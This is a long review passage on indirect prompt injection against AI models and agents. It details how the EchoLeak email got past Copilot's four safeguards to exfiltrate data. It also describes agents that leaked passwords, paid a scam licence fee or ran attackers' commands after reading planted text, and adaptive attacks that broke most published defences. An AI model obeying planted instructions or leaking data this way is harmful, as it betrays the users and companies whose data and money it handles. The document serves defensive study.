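The best-documented flaw is EchoLeak, which Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their company's email, files and chat messages. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send them an email that it may retrieve. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) explains how one such email could make Copilot send private data to an outsider.

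The email first had to get into Copilot's context. Copilot retrieves text that seems relevant to the user's question, so an email on a single subject would rarely come up. The researchers wrote a long email with many sections, each introduced as a guide to a different personnel topic, such as leave of absence. They repeated the instructions in every section, so an employee's question about any of these topics might bring them into the context.

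The instructions were to add the most sensitive information available to a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot put this address in its reply as the location of an image. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, and that request sent the data to the attacker's server. Microsoft had four safeguards that might have stopped or exposed the attack.

| Safeguard | Purpose | How the email got past it |
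|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Block emails that contain instructions for a model | The text addressed the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Link removal | Delete links to outside sites from Copilot's replies | It used another way of writing links, which the filter missed |
| List of approved sites | Stop the browser from loading images from anywhere else | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses |
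| Source references | Show the user which documents Copilot drew on | The text asked the recipient never to refer to the email |

None of these safeguards checked whether text from outside the company was controlling what Copilot did with data from inside it. Ravia calls such control an "LLM scope violation". In terms of the triple (s, u, d), one segment of d determined what Copilot did with the others. Everything in the context was at risk, including the chat history, any files or messages Copilot had retrieved, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

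Like Morris II, the attack Ravia calls "zero-click" still depended on ordinary use of the product, because the employee had to ask Copilot about one of the chosen topics. The researchers found that questions on various topics retrieved the email, but they give no retrieval rate, so there is no way to estimate how long a real attacker would have waited.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Aim wasn't aware of any affected customers either. Microsoft operates Copilot and could have searched its records for signs of the attack, but it didn't explain in the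 reported statement how it knew that nobody had exploited the flaw.

The public vulnerability database entry for EchoLeak, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. This score reflects how much damage an attack could do, not how likely one is. The entry's one-sentence description doesn't specify which step of the attack Microsoft blocked. If Microsoft only closed the route through Teams, an outsider's email could still influence Copilot's answers.

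*EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, calls the flaw the first real-world zero-click prompt injection "exploit" in a production system. In computer security, an exploit is a working method of attack, so the term doesn't mean that criminals used the flaw.

### The same weakness in other products

EchoLeak was less novel than its discoverers suggest. Willison (2025) considered it an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He calls the combination that makes these attacks possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out.

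Developers often try to prevent data theft by limiting an application to a short list of approved outside sites, but this can fail if one of those sites accepts data from anybody. In January 2026, Willison described such a flaw in Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant. Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form stores whatever data a request contains. The company treated the flaw as urgent and fixed it. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a survey of multi-stage injections, describes a similar attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. One of the approved domains had expired, and an attacker could have bought it for $5.

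Coding agents are harder to confine because they can run commands and open web pages. In a 2025 demonstration that Willison also describes, the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in an online integration guide. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the guide, collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, and used its own browser to send them to a malicious site. The 2026 attacks by Choi and colleagues made Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI run the attacker's commands on the user's computer.

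Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw a year after EchoLeak. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, describes a command injection that allowed an unauthorised attacker to obtain information over a network. The description is worded almost the same as EchoLeak's but doesn't identify the input channel, so the flaw may not have involved email.

### Are the multi-stage attacks research or crime?

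*The Promptware Kill Chain* lists 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. It divides an attack into seven possible stages, from getting text into the model's context to causing the final harm. Intermediate stages include surviving into later sessions and spreading to other systems. The paper reports at least 21 cases with four or more stages in its abstract, at least 15 in its introduction and 22 in its summary table. Counting the individual entries also gives 22. The figure of 15 matches the number of such cases from 2025 and January 2026 alone.

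By that count, there were no such cases in 2023, seven in 2024 and 15 in the following 13 months. The paper presents this increase as prompt injection evolving into a form of malware. But the list mixes "incidents and studies" and has no column that separates research from crime. Many of the 22 are clearly researchers' work, including Morris II, EchoLeak and AgentHopper, and the paper's review names no victim for any of the 22.

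The increase therefore reflects changes in products and research more than changes in criminal activity. An attack can't persist into a later session unless the product has a memory or searches stored documents, and it can't spread unless the product can send or publish text. Products gained these abilities during the same period, and researchers tested them. The trend is good evidence that a successful injection can do more damage than in 2023, but poor evidence that criminals are carrying out more injections.

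### Hostile text on live websites

Four reports from 2026 describe instructions for AI systems that people have placed on public websites. In March, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on pages that its own systems had detected. Google searched an archive of the web and published its findings in April. The security company Forcepoint published Sewani's analysis of a set of examples in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two fraudulent campaigns.

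| Report | Method | Pages examined | What the text was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Search for known phrases, then sorting by Gemini, then human review | 2 to 3 billion per monthly archive | Mostly pranks, guidance, promotion and deterrence; no shares given |
| Unit 42 | The company's own detections | Not given | 28.6% irrelevant output, about 8% search manipulation, about 6% unauthorised payments |
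| Sewani | Search for four phrases in the company's own data | Not given | Of ten examples, three sought theft or fraud and two promotion |
| Zscaler | Analysis of selected malicious sites | Not given | Two campaigns, both fraudulent |

The reports don't include enough data to calculate how common these pages are. Google gives the size of the archive but not the number of injections, and the others give examples or percentages without the number of pages searched.

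### Google's crawl and the 32 percent rise

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly web snapshots, for prompt injections. A program first looked for familiar injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matches were harmless, because research papers and security articles quote the same phrases. Gemini then classified each passage by its purpose and by whether it belonged to the surrounding page, and people checked the results.

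Many of the remaining passages were pranks, such as hidden instructions for assistants to change their tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business. Still others tried to keep AI systems away, including one whose site lured them to a page that never finished loading.

Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, all of them simple. The example it published was a site owner's experiment. Several other pages contained instructions for assistants to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. Its researchers didn't find significant use of the advanced methods that others had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted them at scale.

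The search method may have produced part of that result, because someone who copies a well-known phrase is probably less skilled than someone who avoids it. The EchoLeak email addressed a human reader and never mentioned AI, so Google's first filter could easily have missed similar wording on a web page. Google acknowledges that its approach might miss uncommon wording. The crawl is therefore better evidence that crude injections exist than that sophisticated ones are rare.

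Google also reports that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. That could be an increase from 25 pages to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 2,500 to 3,300, which would probably be a real change. The size of the archive could also affect the count, since snapshots range from 2 to 3 billion pages and the largest has 50 percent more pages to search than the smallest. Google calls the increase "relative" but doesn't explain whether it adjusted for the number of pages.

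Google counted attempts to plant text but did not trace what any agent did after reading it, so even a real increase in planted text would not be evidence that the text works. AI News (2026) nevertheless reported Google's study as a warning that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents.

### Pranks, promotion and attempted theft

Sewani describes each of his ten examples, which makes them easier to judge. Three sought money or secrets: one an API key (a password that one program uses to access another), one a $5,000 PayPal transfer and one a donation. Two promoted a person or website. Three tried to disrupt the assistant's answer, one told the assistant to delete what looks like a backup folder, and one directed it to a site's administration page.

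Some of these look like jokes. One page contains a request for a poem about corn, another contains a request to insert the word "cows" repeatedly, and the code on a third labels the injection "AI funnies". The request for an API key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden string in a hacking contest, so it may be part of a puzzle. Sewani nonetheless concludes that attackers have "actively weaponized" indirect injection and that a real-world action follows in every case. He reports no victims and no test in which an agent obeyed any of the ten injections.

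Unit 42 also found many pranks. The largest category, at 28.6 percent, was attempts to make the model produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe for flan. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2 percent, and attempts to get past AI content moderation made up 9.5 percent. It is unclear whether these are shares of pages or of injections, which could matter because about a quarter of the pages contained more than one injection.

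The researchers rate severity by the action requested in the text, not by its likely effect. A hidden line telling an assistant to delete its database counts as critical, even if no assistant that reads the page has a database to delete. Of the injections, 37.8 percent were in plain view. Visible text is better suited to a joke or a notice to AI crawlers than to a secret attack, although one scam site also put its promotional instructions openly in the footer.

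The strongest sign of criminal intent in Unit 42's report is a page that it first described in December 2025. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Its code labelled the methods used to hide these attempts, which included invisible characters, encoded text and several languages. Whoever made the page had put work into it and stood to make money. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack deceived a deployed ad-checking system.

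### A scam that four of 26 models paid

Zscaler investigated a page that posed as documentation for a Python package. Hidden text aimed at AI agents contained a payment link and the claim that they could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence. The same claim appeared in the page's structured data, a machine-readable summary for search engines. An agent might treat this data as more reliable than ordinary text. Agents could also pay in cryptocurrency, and the page issued a fake licence key after payment. Zscaler connected the page to ten code repositories that linked to similar sites.

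To test the page, the researchers built an agent that could browse and make payments, with no spending limit and no real money. They ran it with 26 language models, and four of them (15 percent) made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model, so the success rate per attempt is unknown. It overstates the outcome by calling it "measurable real-world impact", because the agent and the wallet existed only in a sandbox. The test shows that text found on a live site can make some recent models spend money if nothing outside the model prevents it.

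The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. It used hidden text to instruct models to rank the fake site first and treat it as official. When the researchers also supplied the real site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it was one of several sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. Checking a claim against a known official page evidently makes an assistant much harder to fool in this way.

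The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the scam requested, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the requested amount wouldn't prove that an agent had made it, because the page showed human visitors the same payment options.

The reports also overlap, so adding up their cases would count some twice. Unit 42 and Sewani both list the site that asked for $5,000. A site designed to make agents buy running shoes appears in Unit 42's report and among the ten sites that Zscaler connected.

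### Email and tools for sale

Web crawls don't cover email, where a single message can reach an assistant with access to private files. Sublime Security, which sells email protection, has published examples of phishing messages with hidden text intended to get them past AI-based filters. One posed as a healthcare announcement, and the company caught another through ordinary warning signs, such as suspicious links and a first-time sender. In these cases the injection was meant only to get the message delivered, and the scam still depended on deceiving a person.

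Criminals also appear to be interested in buying ready-made attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) reports that people on closed forums are developing and advertising tools for indirect injection. Some services started at about $150 a month, according to eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Proofpoint expects the advertised techniques, including instructions in calendar invitations, to appear in attacks in the following months.

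An advertisement shows that the seller expects to find customers, but not that the tool works or that anyone has used it successfully, and sellers on criminal forums have reason to exaggerate. Even so, the price suggests that an attacker may soon need little money and no skill at writing injections.

### Confirmed harm

None of the four website reports documents a person or company losing money or data because an AI system followed planted text. *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes one financial loss in its review of known incidents. In November 2024, someone took $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by an AI agent called Freysa, using techniques such as posing as an administrator. The attacker wrote to the agent directly, so this wasn't indirect injection. The attack also had only three stages, so it isn't one of the 22 longer attacks.

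The 2022 attack on the recruitment startup's Twitter bot was also real and direct. Direct attacks on public bots are easy to confirm because everyone can see the bot's reply or the missing money. An indirect attack on a private assistant leaves much less evidence. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction not to mention it, and the data left in an apparently ordinary image request. The assistant may also complete the user's task as normal, as GPT-5 often did in INFUSE.

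A small calculation shows how little silence can prove. Suppose 1,000 people had lost data this way, and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of noticing the loss, tracing it to their assistant and reporting it. If these chances were independent, the probability that nobody would report anything would be

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37 percent. Stolen money is easier to notice than copied data, because it shows up on a statement. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore better evidence against widespread payment fraud than against data theft, although a victim might still blame an ordinary scam.

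### Who reports, and what they can miss

Most of the evidence about hostile text comes from companies that sell protection against it. Unit 42, Sewani and Zscaler each mention their company's products alongside their findings. This gives them a reason to exaggerate the threat, for example by describing a poem about corn as a denial-of-service attack. Their examples aren't necessarily false, and others could inspect the sites they identify. Google benefits from appearing vigilant, but it also sells assistants that people might stop trusting.

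Other limitations make the problem look smaller than it is. Common Crawl leaves out sites that require a login or disallow crawlers, including most social media. Public crawls also exclude companies' internal emails and shared documents, which an attacker like the one in EchoLeak would use. An attacker who wants one company's contracts has no reason to publish the attack on the open web.

Surveys of security managers can't show how often prompt injections occur if they ask about something broader. A SecurityBrief article supports its claim that prompt injection "is not theoretical" with a survey in which 91 percent of chief information security officers in Singapore reported a material loss of data in the past year. But a company can also lose data through a stolen laptop or a careless employee.

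### The threats of 2023, three years later

Greshake and colleagues sorted the possible harms into six threats. Researchers have now demonstrated all six against deployed products, and people have attempted a version of each by putting text on live websites.

| Threat | Demonstrated against a product | Attempted on live websites |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Copilot disclosed private data in EchoLeak | A request for an API key |
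| Fraud | Browser agents clicked a button chosen by the attacker | A $3 licence fee and a $5,000 transfer |
| Intrusion | Copilot kept fetching new orders from an attacker's server | An order to open an administration page |
| Malware | The coding agent Devin ran malware after reading a website | Promotion of a fake cryptocurrency site |
| Manipulated content | Hidden text changed answers from ChatGPT's search | Instructions to praise a business or a job applicant |
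| Availability | Bing Chat timed out in the 2023 study itself | An order to print "cabbage" five million times |

In the intrusion category, only the researchers' mock application could fetch new instructions from a server in 2023. By January 2026, an attack called Reprompt had made Microsoft Copilot do the same, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain*.

The list was a better guide to what attackers could do than to how people would mostly use injections. Greshake and colleagues wrote about criminals and governments that target users, but many of the injections on the web come from site owners who are joking, advertising or trying to keep AI systems off their pages. The 2023 list had no separate heading for data destruction, which was the second-largest category in Unit 42's figures. Worms are the prediction with the least support from live websites. Researchers have built several, but none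 of the four website reports describes text instructing an assistant to copy it and pass it on.

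## Trials of defences: how far trust in an input channel can be restored

An application that processes strangers' text can filter out any instructions before the text reaches the main model. "Not what you've signed up for", the 2023 paper that demonstrated indirect injection, describes a dilemma with this defence. A filter that can recognise an instruction in any language or encoding needs roughly the abilities of the model it protects. A model with those abilities has usually been trained to follow instructions, so the planted text could take over the filter as well. A simpler filter without that training would be harder to take over, but it might miss an encoded instruction that the main model can decode.

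Researchers also considered a supervisor model that looks for signs of an attack without receiving the retrieved text. It might detect a scam, but it couldn't detect a false summary without the source, and giving it the source would expose it to the injection. Researchers have since tried training the main model to ignore planted instructions, marking or screening outside data, and limiting what the application can do if the model follows planted instructions anyway.

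### Training a model to rank its instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained a model to prioritise instructions by their source. The system message ranks highest, followed by the user's message, the model's own earlier outputs and, at the bottom, tool outputs. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it shouldn't agree to sell a car for a dollar.

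The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of artificial example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed these at different levels of priority, and trained the model to answer the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without the lower-ranked text. For the web-page examples, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to plant misleading instructions in search results, and used the main model's answer to the clean results as the correct one.

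The new model's robustness improved by up to 63 percent compared with a version fine-tuned without these examples. The largest improvement was against attempts to extract the system prompt, which are direct attacks. Robustness improved by up to 34 percent against kinds of attack the researchers had left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Simply describing the hierarchy in the system prompt worked much less well. The training made the model do worse on two tests of harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as ordinary questions about its system prompt. All the attacks were prepared in advance, and Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would still work.

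The training also simplified the problem by teaching the model to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool reply, but a user may want the assistant to act on requests in their email.

A hierarchy also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to follow the hierarchy gives text more influence once it has a privileged label. An attack called ChatInject exploits this by forging role markers inside a tool's reply. An application can also mislabel text without any forgery, as the mock applications of 2023 did when they delivered strangers' emails as system messages. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and penalises a violation more heavily during training if it overrides a higher level, but the hierarchy still depends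 on correct labels.

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) used only two levels, prompt and data. Their program separates the two with reserved tokens and deletes anything in the data that could imitate those tokens. They then fine-tuned a model on ordinary examples and on examples whose data contained an extra instruction that the correct answer ignored. On Llama and Mistral models, every type of handwritten attack succeeded less than 2 percent of the time, with little or no loss in the quality of ordinary answers.

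Automated attacks did better. On Llama, StruQ reduced the success rate of TAP, in which one language model revises injections for another, from 97 to 9 percent, but it reduced that of GCG, the gradient-guided token search, only from 97 to 58 percent. An attacker who couldn't forge the boundary could therefore still find text that worked from inside the data.

SecAlign uses preference optimisation to train a model to favour replies that do the user's task over replies that follow planted instructions. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2 percent of the time against Meta SecAlign, a later version for agents.

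### Marking and screening the data

Some defences leave the model unchanged. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers and includes instructions in the prompt on how to treat each. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside data, so that the data no longer comes last. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested both on AgentDojo and found that its fixed attacks succeeded in as few as 1 percent of cases. Both methods need few resources, but they still rely on the model to follow the prompt's instructions about the data.

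Other developers place a separate classifier in front of the model. Nasr and colleagues tested four of these. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are versions of BERT trained on harmless texts and known attacks, while Google's Model Armor is proprietary. A small classifier avoids one side of the 2023 dilemma because it only assigns a label, so a planted instruction can't give it a different task. It still faces the other side, since it may miss text unlike its training examples. Wallace's 2019 search could also mislead this kind of model with a few tokens.

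One injection that got past Protect AI's detector shows why misses are hard to avoid. It was written as an office note claiming that company policy required deleting a temporary file whenever someone rescheduled a meeting. Nothing in the wording was plainly hostile, so a classifier strict enough to block it would also block many real office notes. Nasr and colleagues report that detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences they studied.

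Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 emails contains an injection, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of injections and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless emails. The share of flagged emails that really contain an injection is

(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.01 × 9,999) ≈ 0.009

or just under 1 percent. There would be about 111 false alarms for each real one. If the application hides flagged emails, the assistant will miss many genuine messages. If it asks the employee about each one, the employee will probably soon approve them without looking.

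Two further defences try to detect planted text by checking whether it takes over a model. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret word to repeat and tells it to ignore the text that follows. If the word is missing from the reply, the text has probably taken over the detector, so the application rejects the text. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tools' replies. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from planted text, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

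### What happened when the attackers adapted

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that most developers had tested their defences against fixed texts or weak searches. They selected 12 defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, and attacked each with a method they expected to work. In every method, the attacker repeatedly proposes texts, scores the results, and keeps and revises the best attempts. One method used a language model to rewrite earlier injections based on feedback from the target. Another trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning. The researchers also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

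The original evaluations of most of the 12 defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The table gives three examples.

| Defence | Fixed or handwritten attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Below 2% | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

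Against StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase. The attacker usually succeeded by writing text that resembled a system prompt, which the filter for reserved tokens didn't block. Among the classifiers, PIGuard did best, but 71 percent of attacks on an agent it protected still succeeded. The rate was above 90 percent for the other three classifiers.

Data Sentinel and MELON, the two defences that used a model's obedience as a signal, also failed. The attack on Data Sentinel redefined the terms of the user's task without disturbing the secret word, and succeeded in every case. MELON failed in 76 percent of cases when the attacker knew nothing about it, and in 95 percent when the attacker knew the method and could instruct the model to behave innocently if its task was to summarise.

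These rates describe what a well-resourced attacker can eventually achieve. The attackers could see the defended system's responses and revise their text, and for the classifiers they also received the confidence scores. A stranger who sends one email to a company has none of this feedback. The benchmarks differed between defences, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences.

The study shows that a near-zero success rate for known attacks doesn't make a defence secure. The original measurements still describe how the defences handle crude attacks, and that protection has some value because most of the injections researchers have found on public websites are crude. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a broader defence.

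### Training against an attacker that also learns

In earlier research on images, models trained on a fixed set of attacks soon failed against new ones. Optimising the attacks during training made models more robust, at least to attacks of the same kind. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI applied this second method to prompt injection.

GPT-Red is a language model that learns to write injections while other models learn to resist them. Each round has these steps:

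1. A program picks a task, a defending model, one place where the attacker can write (such as the body of an email) and a goal for the attacker, such as sending out a password.
2. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real outsider couldn't control. A rejected attack earns no reward.
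4. The defender continues the task with the planted text in its context.
5. The program rewards the attacker if it reached its goal, and the defender if it resisted and completed the user's task. It then updates both models.

Rewarding the defender for completing the task discourages it from becoming safe by doing nothing. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a few similar tricks, but with several defenders it learned to look for each one's weaknesses. Its first attacks were plain orders to ignore earlier instructions, and later ones imitated the defender's own reasoning. The training started from GPT-5.5 and took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a main GPT-5 model.

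OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red made the agent reduce an expensive item to $0.50, order another item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel a customer's order. GPT-Red's message contained forged details identifying the sender as a trusted administrator. Like the agent data injections of Choi and colleagues, it worked by misrepresenting where the text came from.

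### Developers' own figures

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train several previous models. The table shows OpenAI's results beside those of Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Each company tested its own models.

| Model | Attack | Safeguards outside the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Human attacks from the Arena, replayed | Not stated | None succeeded |
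| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red, in the Arena's scenarios | Off | Below 4% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-5.6 | Attacks and tasks withheld from training | Not stated | Model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Group of agents, up to 320 attempts per scenario | Off | 34% of scenarios broken |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Adaptive attack, up to 25 attempts per scenario | On | 7.5% of scenarios broken |

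The perfect result on replayed attacks is the least informative, for the same reason as a low rate on AgentDojo's template. The rate below 4 percent comes from an adaptive attacker, but OpenAI used the same attacker to train the model. An attacker that works differently might find weaknesses that neither GPT-Red nor GPT-5.6 had encountered. Kurakin and colleagues found that models that looked robust against one attacker could fail against a stronger one.

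Attacks withheld from training are a harder test. OpenAI sorted one set by how often each attack had worked on a defending model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also withheld whole types of task, including coding with tools. GPT-5.6 resisted most of the withheld attacks, which is good evidence that it learned more than a list of known texts, but it failed nearly half of the tests in the worst category. OpenAI notes that scoring errors and ambiguous cases kept some results below 100 percent, so the true failure rate may be lower.

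Newer models resist some attacks much better than earlier ones. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy but not against GPT-Red, resisted 5.2 percent of direct injections that forged the model's reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training against GPT-Red.

These figures give little indication of how much the outside safeguards add, because neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind reports the same attack on the same model with and without them. OpenAI says its test with GPT-Red overstates what real attackers could achieve, because its products have further protections. In Google DeepMind's test with such protections on, a publicly available attack did even worse than the company's own attack, succeeding in two of 80 scenarios.

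Kurakin and colleagues isolated the effect of hiding the target's reasoning from the attacker. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked a copy of itself with up to 150 attempts per scenario, it broke 39 percent of the scenarios if it could see the target's reasoning and 27 percent if it could not. With Gemini 4 Argon as the target, the rate fell from 8 percent to zero. Hiding the reasoning hinders an attacker who practises on the product, but it doesn't make the model better at recognising planted text.

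### CaMeL and limits outside the model

System-level defences are built on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey planted text. CaMeL, a 2025 design, plans each task before the application opens any outside data, so instructions in that data can't change the plan. Rules outside the model control where data may go.

Suppose an employee tells an email assistant to send Priya, a colleague, the file she asked for in her latest message. A planning model receives this request and the list of tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

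```
email = latest_email(from="Priya")
title = extract(email, "name of the file she wants")
file  = find_file(title)
send_email(to=address_book("Priya"), attachment=file)
```

An ordinary program then runs these lines in order. The `extract` step calls a second model, which processes the email but has no tools. The program labels each value with its origin and, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains, checks every tool call against rules that use those labels.

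Suppose Priya's message quotes a stranger's email containing hidden text that tells the assistant to send a contract to an outside address. The second model may follow that instruction, but it can return only a file title. The plan has no line that sends anything to that address, and the email cannot add one.

The stranger's text could still change the title, so that the third line finds a list of salaries. A rule that lets the assistant send files only to people with permission to open them would stop the last line if Priya lacked permission. If she had it, she would receive the wrong file, but the stranger could not choose who receives the data.

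A list of permitted tools would give less protection than CaMeL. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that if an application is allowed to send email at all, an injection can hide private data in a message that looks normal. CaMeL's rules depend on which data a message contains and where that data came from, not on whether the wording looks suspicious, so rephrasing the same forbidden request doesn't help an attacker.

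FIDES, another design from 2025, also relies on information-flow control, which tracks where data comes from and where it may go. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke works this way, so their results are evidence neither for nor against CaMeL and FIDES. Five of the 14 researchers had also helped to design CaMeL, and an outside team that tried as hard to break these systems would provide better evidence.

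### What such a system leaves open

CaMeL can't ensure that what the assistant tells the user is true. If the employee asks for a summary of an email, the plan is to open it, summarise it and show the result. The second model writes the summary, and an instruction planted in the email can make it leave out a deadline or invent a debt. No tool call breaks a rule, because the plan allows the assistant to show the employee a summary. Bing Chat's denial that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize was this kind of harm.

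False content can also cause a harmful action if the plan uses it. If the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice, the account number has to come from the invoice, which may be forged. A rule could require the user to approve any account number taken from an email, but this would add little protection unless the user checked the number against another source.

Other requests can't be planned in advance. If an employee asks the assistant to do whatever the morning's emails require, the plan has to depend on those emails. The application can refuse, ask for approval at each step, or let outside text affect its decisions, but the last option would bring back the original risk.

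The rules and the program that enforces them can also contain mistakes. CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some of the language's features, such as the way errors can change which code runs next, make it hard to prove where information can flow. If a plan stops only when a private file contains a certain word, anyone who sees it stop learns that the file contains that word. The paper recommends a smaller language designed for security, with simple conditions and loops that must end.

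Strict limits can also make an agent much less useful. The strictest system that Choi and colleagues tested blocked all their forged data, but with it the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as without it. A different design or better rules might reduce this loss, but some loss is hard to avoid because many ordinary tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something new.

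### Several layers or hard limits

Many researchers hope to make the risk manageable by combining imperfect defences. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should use several kinds of protection together rather than rely on hardening the model alone. One reason, according to Chu (2026) in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, is that a check on one part of an agent, such as its model, memory or tools, can't detect an attack confined to another part. For example, a filter on today's emails won't catch an instruction that entered the agent's memory last month.

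Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the system involved and the time an attack takes to unfold. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, and three of those had documented attacks. One person did all the sorting. The survey also leaves out most unpublished industry work, so products may have fewer gaps than the literature.

How much several layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose an application has three safeguards, each of which misses 10 percent of attacks. If the misses are unrelated, the share that gets past all three is

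0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent. That might be a fair estimate for crude injections sent to many people. But an attacker who can test text against the whole system will look for an injection that beats all three at once. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when they combined several detectors, and the EchoLeak email got past four different safeguards in Microsoft's product. Against such an attacker, multiplying the rates gives false confidence.

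The other view is that an agent's authority should have limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. David C, for example, advises limiting the model's tools with outside controls. Willison's "lethal trifecta" leads to a similar rule, that one agent should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out. On this view, even a 1 percent chance of failure is too high for a large bank transfer, because the attacker can try again and the victim can't undo the loss.

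Advocates of layered defences can reply that such limits would rule out much of what people want from an agent. An email assistant needs access to private data, strangers' messages and the ability to reply, which are all three parts of the trifecta. A common compromise is to ask the user to approve each risky step. "The Instruction Hierarchy" suggested this in 2024, but it fails when the approval request is vague or repeats the attacker's false information, as happened in several of the products that Choi and colleagues attacked.

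The two views can often be combined, since a hard limit, such as a rule that stops an assistant from sending files outside the company, can be one of the layers. They conflict when nobody has found a limit that leaves the agent useful for a task, such as managing an entire inbox without supervision. A developer who relies on layers could release such an agent and watch for attacks, while one who insists on hard limits would withhold access to the inbox until a suitable limit exists.
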